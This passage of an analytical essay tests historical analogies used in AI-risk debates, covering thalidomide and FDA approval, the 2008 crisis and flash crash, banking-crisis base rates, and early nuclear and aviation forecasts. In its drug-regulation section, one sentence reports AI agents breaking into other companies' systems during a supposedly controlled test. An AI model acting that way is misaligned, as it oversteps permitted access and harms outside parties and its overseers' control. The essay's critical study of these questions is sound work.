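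Doctors who noticed the malformations also had to consider other explanations. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a short biography of an American cardiologist who investigated the disaster, mentions genetic disease, pollution and nuclear radiation. In 1958 a German doctor, Karl Beck, publicly blamed nuclear weapons tests, and a member of parliament asked the government to investigate. The official report rejected the link with radiation and also denied that malformations had become unusually frequent. Beck was right that there was a problem, but he had misidentified its cause.

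Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner, gave a different warning in a letter to the British Medical Journal in December 1960, reporting numbness and cramps in patients who had taken thalidomide for months. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first documented case of a malformed child to 1956, before the drug went on sale. But strong evidence linking the drug to malformations came only in November 1961, from Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reached the same conclusion independently. Grünenthal and Distillers withdrew the drug within weeks, and the epidemic ended at about the same time as the last exposed pregnancies.

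Estimates of thalidomide's toll vary. For West Germany, Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn give some 5,000 affected children, but others give about 2,500. Britain had roughly 2,000. Up to 40 per cent of the severely affected babies died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage.

### Frances Kelsey's refusal

The American application reached Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor, in September 1960, during her first month as an FDA reviewer. Congress had passed a law in 1938 requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a badly made antibiotic syrup, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 people. But the law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

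Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and, for more than a year, repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Florence's letter made her worry specifically about nerve damage, and she later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell, which held the American licence, sent people to see her dozens of times, and Javorsky writes that even colleagues at the FDA criticised her. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after the news from Europe.

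When Frances Kelsey first refused to approve thalidomide, she had noticed only that the company had not shown what it claimed, and she had no evidence of birth defects. This is the case's best support for Tegmark's proposal, because it shows that a gatekeeper can stop a harm without predicting it.

The United States had about 4.4 times as many births a year as West Germany. If Americans had used thalidomide as West Germans did, and for as long, the West German figures imply that roughly 11,000 to 22,000 American children would have been affected. Kelsey probably prevented far fewer cases than that, since the drug would have been on sale in America for only about a year before Lenz's discovery. Tegmark's figure of a hundred thousand is too high even as an estimate of what would have happened without her.

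But American regulation was not a complete success, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for "testing" with hardly any supervision. Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, several hundred of them pregnant. Many of the doctors kept no proper records, so the trial contributed nothing to the discovery of the drug's harm. The count of 17 children is a minimum, because federal investigators were building a criminal case and did not look for every victim. Jennifer Vanderbes argues in her 2023 book *Wonder Drug* that there were many more. Javorsky's account of the refusal does not mention the tablets given out for testing.

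The American success also depended on the disaster abroad, because Kelsey delayed the drug until doctors elsewhere discovered its effects from the children it had harmed. If every country had refused the drug, Grünenthal would have had to supply the missing evidence or give up, and nobody can say whether the tests of 1960 would have found the problem. An optimist who presents the American result as ordinary institutions coping with a new hazard should mention this, and also that the law would have let the drug through automatically if Kelsey had missed a deadline.

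Two less famous examples, though not controlled experiments, make Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide look less like the luck of having one exceptional official. An expert committee in East Germany also rejected the drug, and the country had between 12 and 80 known cases, from pills that people smuggled in from the West. Austria restricted thalidomide to prescription and had relatively few cases. Lists of disasters omit quiet successes like these.

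### How often approved drugs turn out to be unsafe

Karen Lasser, Zaina Qureshi and Nicholas Downing each led a study of how often drugs go wrong, which followed all the new drugs the FDA had approved over a period of years.

| Study | Years of approval | Drugs approved | Withdrawn for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues (2002) | 1975–1999 | 548 | 16 | 2.9% |
| Qureshi and colleagues (2011) | 1980–2009 | 740 | 26 | 3.5% |
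| Downing and colleagues (2017) | 2001–2010 | 222 | 3 | 1.4% |

The study periods overlap, so the rows cannot be added together, and problems with the newest drugs in each study had the least time to emerge. Withdrawal is also a narrow definition of failure. Downing and colleagues found that 32 per cent of the drugs they studied had a later safety action, usually a new warning. Still, the withdrawal rate was below 4 per cent in all three studies, which is lower than the thalidomide case alone would suggest.

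This is a real base rate, but it covers only drugs that had already won approval. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, and some of the rest fail because they are toxic. An optimist who cited the 3 per cent to show that new products are rarely dangerous would commit the same survivorship bias that critics find in the list of foolish fears.

The rate also counts a withdrawn drug, such as Merck's painkiller Vioxx, as one failure regardless of how many people it hurt. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. On that estimate, Vioxx injured far more people than thalidomide did worldwide, although it had gone through large trials and thalidomide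 had not. A withdrawal also does not prove that a drug was dangerous. The maker of the morning-sickness drug Debendox withdrew it in 1983 amid lawsuits over birth defects that later research did not confirm, and McBride, who had warned about thalidomide in 1961, had falsified data against it.

Tegmark's remark that regulation fixed the problem is therefore about half right. Vargesson notes that nothing on the scale of thalidomide's birth defects has happened since drug testing changed, though thalidomide has harmed children in Brazil more recently because leprosy patients shared their pills. West Germany was slow to learn from the disaster. Its research foundation afterwards followed 14,800 pregnancies, partly to find other dangerous drugs. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn report that the analysis excluded women who had existing gynaecological illnesses or kept taking prescription medicines, who together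 accounted for 59 per cent of the pregnancies. It identified no harmful drug. Schering kept selling Duogynon, a hormonal pregnancy test that doctors suspected of causing malformations, until 1981, years after several other countries had stopped such tests. Whether Duogynon did any harm is still disputed, and a study that excluded so many of the women taking medicines was unlikely to settle the question.

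### What the 1962 law cost

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying to pass a bill aimed largely at high drug prices. The thalidomide scandal revived it in a different form, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug and prove with well-controlled studies that it worked. They also had to report adverse effects, and doctors running trials had to get their patients' consent.

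The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked very well as a sedative. Economists have argued about this requirement since it became law, because trials of effectiveness are slow and expensive.

Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the amendments in 1973. American companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year afterwards. His statistical model, fitted to the earlier years, predicted that the number would have stayed near its old level without the amendments, so he attributed the whole fall to them. He found little benefit, because by his measures doctors and patients had mostly abandoned ineffective drugs without help from the government. He concluded that consumers had lost overall, by as much as they would have from a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

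One weakness is that new drug introductions had already begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require comparable proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If America would otherwise have had the same decline as Britain, its regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. That is a large effect, but much of the decline had other causes. Javorsky herself reports an eightyfold fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research from 1950 to 2010, and a law passed in 1962 cannot have caused all of a decline that began in 1950.

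Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs has held up less well. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged his calculation of benefits, which used what doctors bought as evidence of what worked. The amendments also required a review of drugs approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 the FDA had dealt with 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Many were minor or combination products, so the count isn't directly comparable with Peltzman's figures, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the market had already eliminated ineffective drugs.

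The evidence on delay supports the critics more, at least for the early decades. William Wardell compared drugs introduced from 1962 to 1971 and found nearly four times as many available only in Britain as only in America. The gap later closed. From 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. For drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, Downing and others found a median review time of 322 days in America, 366 in the European Union and 393 in Canada. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews of the fee era saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn by their makers led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Daniel Carpenter, who also wrote the paper on an FDA for AI, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the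 data.

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. Parents, journalists and senators could see the children whom thalidomide harmed, but a patient who dies because a useful drug is two years late looks like any other patient who died of the disease. Javorsky observes that regulators have little incentive to take risks, because they face political blame for a bad approval. Famous disasters therefore skew regulators' judgement as well as advocates' choice of examples, and someone who cites thalidomide in favour of an approval agency should also count the patients harmed by delay, even though none of them are famous.

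### An approval agency for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further. They think it works for drugs because the regulator can identify the molecule and the firm responsible for it, can see that testing is going on, and has reviewers who usually know where to look for trouble, such as the liver, and can estimate its probability from past data.

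Thalidomide should make people doubt the last condition. Reviewers look for birth defects today largely because of thalidomide. Testing can miss a whole category of harm that nobody has thought of, and Carpenter and Ezell expect this kind of uncertainty to be worse for AI. In the debate, Ball made the related point that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific statements about an aircraft's parts, rather than proof that it will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such a list for a system that does almost everything. He also feared that businesses threatened by AI would use the agency to block it.

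A pessimist can answer that Kelsey had no list either. She put the burden of proof on the company, which failed to meet it. But the maker of a safe drug can meet that burden. Tests on pregnant rabbits and a follow-up of the women who took thalidomide could have exposed the danger, and a harmless drug would have passed both. If no developer can produce comparable evidence about an advanced AI system, even a safe one, the same rule amounts to a ban. Tegmark would probably accept a ban on superintelligence. The history of drugs cannot establish that he should, because the failure rate of medicines is not the failure rate of new technologies, and thalidomide is famous for being the worst case among thousands of medicines.

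The 2.5 million thalidomide tablets distributed in US trials may be a more useful precedent than the FDA's refusal to approve the drug. An agency that controls only a product's release leaves its testing unsupervised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during what was supposed to be a controlled test, before there was any release for a regulator to block. Congress dealt with the equivalent gap in drug regulation in 1962 by extending the FDA's authority to clinical trials.

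## Financial crises and the record of predicting them

Economists have counted more than 160 banking crises since 1970, compared with three major accidents at power reactors. When an argument about AI cites the financial crisis of 2008, readers can therefore use a long record to check how often such crises happen and how often warnings of them prove right. Writers on AI also cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded within about half an hour.

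### How the 2008 crisis happened

1. In the early 2000s, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who could keep up the payments only if house prices went on rising. The lenders sold most of these "subprime" loans to banks, so they lost little if the borrowers defaulted.
2. Banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the payments in layers, called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche got their money first, and holders of the junior tranche took the first losses. Banks then pooled tranches from many such deals and divided them again, which produced collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs.
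3. Rating agencies, which the sellers paid, gave much of this debt their top grade, AAA. Their models assumed that borrowers in different places would rarely default together.
4. Banks held a lot of the debt themselves and financed it with short-term loans, some of which they had to renew every day. A bank with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own money is ruined if those assets lose about 3.3 per cent of their value.
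5. House prices began to fall across the country in 2006, and borrowers did default together. Outsiders could not tell which banks held the bad debt, so they stopped lending even to banks that may have been sound.
6. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. A day later the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rescued AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed CDOs for banks around the world. Credit dried up, a deep recession followed, and governments bailed out banks with public money.

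A small example shows how much depended on the assumption in the third step. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the senior holders lose money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the senior holders have about a 1 in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a national housing slump, and each loan has a 32 per cent chance of default in a slump and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 5 per cent chance of default overall, but the senior holders now lose money about one time in ten.

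### What writers on AI take from 2008

Some researchers fear that AI systems will also fail together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that a few leading models may end up making decisions for a vast number of agents that only appear to differ. A flaw in one model would then have the same effect as the housing slump in the example. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, mentions "correlated AI agents sparking a financial meltdown" as a possible disaster.

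One expert in the survey expected competition to make firms release models even when they knew serious harm was probable. Banks faced similar pressure before the 2008 crisis. In a well-known example, Charles Prince said of risky lending in July 2007, four months before he lost his job as head of Citigroup, that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance".

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, cites the crisis when warning about AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which the British Christian charity CARE summarizes an interview he gave, he said that collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were badly regulated because few people understood them, and he feared that AI could create financial systems that only AI can understand. Harari had also backed a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

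*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the broader lesson that many institutions can each make reasonable choices that together threaten the whole system. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which considers letting private companies regulate AI under government supervision, uses the rating agencies to warn that private regulators without strong oversight may compete by lowering their standards. The paper says the official American inquiry put the blame squarely on the agencies, which overstates the finding. The inquiry called their failures essential to the collapse, but it also blamed regulators, reckless executives and excessive borrowing.

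In *After the Music Stopped*, his history of the 2008 crisis, former Federal Reserve vice chairman Alan Blinder lists seven main causes, including unreliable credit ratings, lax regulation, heavy borrowing and pay schemes that rewarded bankers for taking extreme risks. He also lists "disgraceful banking practices", which don't fit the picture of individually reasonable choices. With seven causes to choose from, writers can use the crisis to support almost any lesson, and none of these writers can show that their chosen cause would have been enough without the others.

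MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) makes the most careful use of the 2008 financial crisis, and one of the earliest. It reports on work that MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares are based, asked Jonah Sinick to do. Sinick looked at how policy-makers had handled earlier events that resembled the invention of AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI smarter than people) in up to six respects, such as unpredictable timing and the need for difficult coordination. MIRI promised beforehand to publish the full correspondence, which made it harder to drop an inconvenient result. It set aside climate change, an obvious example for a pessimist, because the expected harm was much smaller and would fall mainly on poor people, not on policy-makers.

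Sinick argued that many powerful people had good reason to prevent the financial crisis, since it would hurt them, and still failed. He blamed overconfidence, neglect of unlikely disasters, and the fact that some of the risks fell outside every agency's responsibilities. MIRI concluded that the case gives "some small reason to be concerned" about AGI. An optimist could reply that people take more care when their lives are at stake, and MIRI noted that the crisis was not a matter of life and death for almost anyone involved. It answered that people who think the risk from AI is small will leave the problem to somebody else.

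The conclusion is modest and the procedure was open, but the result was still one-sided. Both cases that Sinick counted as evidence about policy-makers, the financial crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, reflected badly on them. MIRI judged the eradication of smallpox only somewhat comparable to AGI and left the quick international response to ozone-destroying chemicals for further study. It described the findings as initial, and its account of 2008 relied only on Blinder's book.

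### The flash crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the flash crash a standard example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A review by Grossi (2016), also titled *Superintelligence*, quotes his account at length.

Share prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund's computer program began to sell futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), drawing on the New York Times, puts the order at $4.1 billion and notes that the program sold without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume. The fund's program treated high volume as a sign of willing buyers, so it sold faster. Then many of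 the fast traders withdrew, and prices kept falling. At 2:45 an automatic circuit breaker halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon made up most of the loss, which had reached about $1 trillion in market value.

Bostrom uses the flash crash to show that simple programs, each doing what its designers intended, can together produce a result nobody wanted, and it supports that claim well. Grossi goes further and advises readers to replace *The Terminator* with the flash crash as their metaphor for the dangers of AI. He imagines a disaster in which a computer doesn't stop because nobody programmed it to stop in that situation. But in the passage he quotes, the exchange's computers did stop, because somebody had planned for a fall too fast for human traders to handle. Bostrom also pointed out in the book that automation helped end the crash as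 well as cause it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the 2010 flash crash a "historical precedent for gradual loss of control", since automated trading spread over years before it failed within minutes. The paper acknowledges that nobody died or lost any autonomy. It is hard to see the crash as a loss of control, because exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards and regulators soon introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. The crash is better evidence that people can come to depend on a system before they know how it behaves under stress.

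Researchers also disagree about how far the algorithms were to blame. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) cites a study by Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues for the claim that people largely attribute the crash to the rise of algorithmic trading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites the same study for the finding that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In 2016 the London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the market with orders he never meant to execute, some of them placed on the day of the crash. How much those orders affected the crash is still disputed.

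### Counting banking crises

The fullest count comes from Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, which covers 1970 to 2025. Their definition of a crisis has two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, such as bank runs or heavy losses, and the government must respond with significant measures. The second condition usually requires at least three of these six:

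- freezing deposits or closing the banks temporarily;
- nationalising important banks;
- spending at least 3 per cent of GDP on restructuring banks;
- lending banks at least 5 per cent of their deposits and foreign liabilities;
- guaranteeing banks' debts on a large scale;
- buying assets worth at least 5 per cent of GDP.

Severe enough losses count as a crisis on their own. By this definition, Laeven and Valencia find 164 crises, or about three a year worldwide, including some borderline cases. Most countries have had at least one, and Argentina has had four.

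Even an honest count of financial crises involves choices about what to include, but here those choices only slightly change the estimated rate for a single country. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) compares three lists of crises since 1950. One list includes British crises in 1973, 1991 and 2008, and another adds 1984 and 1995. For the countries and years that all three lists cover, the chance of a crisis starting in a given country in a given year was between 2.8 and 3.5 per cent, or roughly one crisis every 29 to 36 years.

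Crises come in waves, so a short record can mislead. Laeven and Valencia found few crises in the mid-2000s, and somebody who judged the danger in 2006 from the previous few years would have been reassured just before a new wave began. That wave was unusual because it hit so many rich countries. In the median crisis in a high-income country, output over four years fell short of its earlier trend by a total of about 32 per cent of one year's GDP, compared with 11 per cent in poorer countries. Citing 2008 therefore gives a fair idea of how banking crises can happen but exaggerates how bad they usually are.

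### Contained crises

A list of crises leaves out those that governments averted. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The American authorities protected all its depositors and set up a lending facility for other banks. In the same month, Credit Suisse, which held about 14 per cent of Swiss banking assets, had to be sold to UBS. Laeven and Valencia count neither episode as a systemic crisis. Emergency lending in Switzerland reached 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, just below their 5 per cent threshold, which they acknowledge is a matter of judgement.

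Many people expected the pandemic to cause a wave of bank failures in 2020, but it didn't. Laeven and Valencia credit enormous government support and the reforms made after 2008, which forced banks to build up capital in good times that they could use in a crisis. If they are right, the danger was real and these measures averted it.

The stock market crash of 1987 is an older example that also involved interacting programs. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a computer-guided strategy of selling index futures whenever prices fell. Their sales lowered prices further, which led to more sales. On 19 October the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent, a much larger fall than in the flash crash. The next morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with cash. The American economy kept growing, and the index passed its earlier peak within two years.

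Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. At the start of 1998 it held about $25 of assets for every $1 of its own. After Russia defaulted on its debts that August, many of the fund's seemingly unrelated bets lost money together. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that the effects of a sudden collapse would spread, so it brought the fund's creditors together. Fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion for 90 per cent of the fund, with no public money involved. Other markets soon calmed.

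People disagree about whether the 1998 rescue of the fund was a success. In 1999 the economist Kevin Dowd argued that the Federal Reserve should have stayed out of it, because investors would now expect help whenever a large firm got into trouble. Economists call this problem moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. If Dowd was right, the rescue made the 2008 crisis more likely, and optimists who count the rescue as a success must also accept some of the blame for that crisis. Defenders of the rescue reply that the fund's partners lost most of their fortunes, which would discourage others from copying them. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe how the following decade would have gone without the rescue. The same doubt applies to 2023, when the authorities protected depositors whose accounts were far above the insured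 limit.

### How often warnings prove right

One of Sinick's examples was Brooksley Born, who headed the American agency that regulates futures markets. In 1998 she proposed looking into the unregulated trade in derivatives, the contracts that later brought down AIG. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her, and Congress stopped her agency from acting. She was right, but a fair test of such predictions would also include warnings of crises that never happened.

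Greenwood and colleagues provide data on a mechanical kind of warning, covering 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They put a country in the business "red zone" when, over the previous three years, growth in business debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of all cases and growth in share prices was in the top third. The household red zone used household debt and house prices, with the same cut-offs. A looser "yellow zone" lowered both cut-offs. The table counts each year that a country spent in a zone as one warning.

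| Type of warning | Warnings | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 (55%) | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 (63%) | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 (64%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 (21%) | 7 of 44 |
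| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 412 (80%) | 41 of 50 |

When neither debt nor prices were growing quickly, the chance of a crisis within three years was only about 7 per cent. A red-zone warning is therefore informative even though it is wrong more often than right. Greenwood and colleagues devised the indicator after most of the crises had happened, which could have made it look more accurate than it is. But they got similar results when they used only cut-offs available at the time, and when they left out 2008.

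The fourth column counts some early warnings as failures. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007, so the three-year rule counts the warnings of 2002 and 2003 as wrong. Other warnings may have led governments to act in time to prevent a crisis. The true share of false alarms is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, but nobody knows by how much. When no crisis followed a warning, the economy usually grew at a normal pace.

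These results seem to conflict with the view of the officials in charge in 2008, but both can be right because they concern different predictions. Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson all said afterwards that such crises cannot be predicted. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) agrees, calling the role of subprime loans in 2008 "obvious after the event but practically impossible to discover before", given how many false signals an analyst faces. The red zone shows that a country is in danger, but not which product will fail or when. A regulator who knew only that the danger was high could still have made banks hold more capital.

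Greenwood and colleagues could compare their warnings with 50 crises, but nobody can test warnings about AI this way because there has been no AI catastrophe. Their figures don't apply to AI either, since they describe a formula applied to debt and prices, not experts' judgement about a new technology.

### Recovery and its limits

A pessimist who cites 2008 to show that complex systems break down and that capable people miss the signs is not misrepresenting the record. Such crises recur at a substantial rate, but every one in the database left behind a functioning society. In The Guardian's *AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Financial Crisis, Says Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), Harari conceded that a financial crisis created by AI would not destroy civilisation, "at least not directly".

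Greenwood and colleagues note that growth usually returns to its old rate after a financial crisis, but output stays below its earlier path. They cite a review by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that estimated the lasting loss at about 145 per cent of a year's GDP on average. The indirect effects can be worse. Sebastian Doerr and three colleagues found that German towns more exposed to the failure of a large bank in 1931 later swung more strongly to the Nazis.

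Economies also recovered from financial crises because central banks and governments could intervene. A central bank can create money when every private lender has run out, and a government can take over a failed bank without its managers' consent. Pessimists doubt that anyone would have comparable power over a superintelligent AI. Financial history can't settle that question, because no bank has ever been able to resist this kind of intervention.

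*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) cites the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators introduced capital buffers and stress tests instead of banning innovation. It proposes a similar arrangement for advanced AI, with safety margins that can be adjusted as risks build up and a system for reporting dangers. Bank regulators used losses from earlier crises to help set their margins, and revised them when they proved too thin. An AI regulator could do the same only by learning from failures as limited as the flash crash.

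## Stories from early nuclear physics and flight

Writers who argue that experts fail to foresee new technologies usually rely on a few stories, unlike the economists who count banking crises. The philosopher Toby Ord tells three of these stories in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky had already told the same three in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, along with a fourth about the secrecy of the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that a confident dismissal by eminent scientists is a good reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but not a good enough reason to bet our lives that it isn't.

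In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird checked the stories one by one. Such direct checks of pessimists' historical examples are rare. Aird largely agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky, and objected only that their cases support their claims less clearly than they imply. Several readers of his post thought even this objection was too harsh.

All four stories are about whether a technology was possible or close, not whether it was dangerous. Even if they were accurate, they would support only part of the case for AI risk.

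### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ord tells the same Rutherford story as Russell. In his version, Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the harnessing of atomic energy "moonshine" one night in 1933, and Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning.

Rutherford did call hopes of atomic power moonshine. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reprints what The Times reported on 12 September 1933. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and he correctly called them a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy. But he also said that anyone who looked for power in "the transformation of the atoms" was talking moonshine, so the context excuses only part of the remark. Some newspapers left out the context. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported simply that experiments had proved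 such hopes to be moonshine.

Szilard's half of the story needs more correction. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. While waiting at a traffic light, he realised that if someone found an element that emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction, but he knew of no such element. The patent application he filed in 1934 relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, and the device it described would not have worked. The reaction he needed was the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. A physicist who read Szilard's application in 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it.

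Aird took his objections from a footnote where Ord says that Rutherford's confidence irritated Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Aird thought this made the timing of Szilard's discovery less surprising. A commenter replied that it strengthens Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to provoke a discovery. If dismissals regularly had that effect, the commenter added, the greatest risks would be the ones experts most confidently ruled out. Aird doubted that forecasts usually backfire but conceded that he might have been wrong about this point.

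His other objection is stronger. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the atom's energy and talked down the prospect to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as fearing that people might unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. Ord mentions Jenkin's theory and answers that the public still could not have trusted what the leading authority told them. That is true, but it is a different lesson from the one about an expert who failed to see the danger, because if Jenkin is right, Rutherford saw it and hid it.

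### Fermi's ten per cent

In Ord's second story, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, less than four years before he ran the first one. Russell tells this story too. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives more of the conversation. Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said that it was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

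Aird argues that Fermi's figure of 10 per cent changes how his forecast should be judged. Most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10 per cent, so Fermi expressed himself badly, but his estimate may have been sound. If a good forecaster gives many events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them should happen. Anyone who looked through ten such forecasts, on unrelated subjects, would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one where the event happened, and could present that forecast as a blunder. To judge Fermi fairly, one would need to see his other forecasts.

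One commenter thought this missed the point, because "remote" misleads listeners whether the expert's estimate is bad or only his wording. The commenter added that experts who privately give advanced AI a 10 per cent chance may prefer to call it remote in public. The commenter also noted that Fermi had thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, which shows how little even he could know so soon before building a reactor. Aird replied that people can ask an expert for a number, as Rabi did, but agreed that experts often have reasons not to give one.

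Fermi's guess looks more reasonable given what physicists knew in early 1939. They had just learned that uranium nuclei split, but they had not yet measured how many neutrons came out. Within about three months, teams in Paris and New York, including Fermi's, had found enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible.

Yudkowsky and Soares obscure this history. The If Anyone Builds It page goes straight from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's response, and calls Hitler Germany's new chancellor, though he was no longer new by 1939, when Fermi responded. A reader could easily conclude that Fermi rejected the idea years before fission was discovered. The page also dismisses possible reasons for his doubt because they pointed to a false conclusion, but a 10 per cent estimate is not wrong just because the event happened. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing when they say that "Nuts!" sounds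 more certain than 10 per cent.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Ord and Yudkowsky both say that Wilbur Wright thought flight was fifty years away two years before he and his brother Orville achieved it. The evidence is a 1908 speech in Paris in which Wright recalled saying so to Orville in 1901. Aird suggests that Wright may have made the story up to impress his audience, misremembered, or said it in a moment of frustration. Even if he meant it, he said it once and in private, so it reveals little about the forecasts experts make in public.

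A commenter objected that this was speculation and that Aird had no evidence against the usual reading. Another doubted that these stories were any worse than most expert predictions, and warned that a critic can always find a reason not to count a failed prediction. The warning is fair, because someone who excuses failures but keeps successes is also choosing cases by their outcome.

There is good reason, however, to suspect that Wright spoke out of frustration. The brothers' 1901 glider performed even worse than their disappointing 1900 one. They then built a wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing designs and corrected earlier calculations of lift and drag. Their next glider flew hundreds of times in 1902. If Wright remembered the date correctly, he made the remark at a low point, and the brothers had much better evidence within about a year.

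Ord says the list of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away is so familiar that it has become a cliché, but he names none of them. Yudkowsky links to a list without sources. Aird checked its first and last quotations and could confirm only the first. The astronomer Simon Newcomb would have given Ord and other pessimists a stronger example, because he published his forecast and gave reasons for it. In September 1901 he argued in McClure's Magazine that carrying a man through the air at will would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force. The Wrights proved him wrong within a few years.

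### Secrecy and the atomic bomb

Yudkowsky points out that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. He expects AGI to also arrive without a "fire alarm", a sign so clear that everyone agrees it is time to act.

Aird found the prediction plausible but thought the bomb was a poor comparison. Governments developed it in wartime secrecy, whereas the leading AI companies were quite open when he wrote in 2020. More people also knew about the bomb than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own nuclear programmes, and Soviet leaders knew about the German and American ones. Yet most people who worked on the Manhattan Project did not know its purpose, and Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president.

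Some evidence suggests that many outsiders could see that nuclear weapons were possible but not when they would arrive, though Aird knew of no clear evidence about what outsiders had expected. The New York Times ran a front-page story about the power of uranium-235 in May 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. In 1944 an American science-fiction magazine printed a story that described a uranium bomb so plausibly that security agents questioned the magazine's editor.

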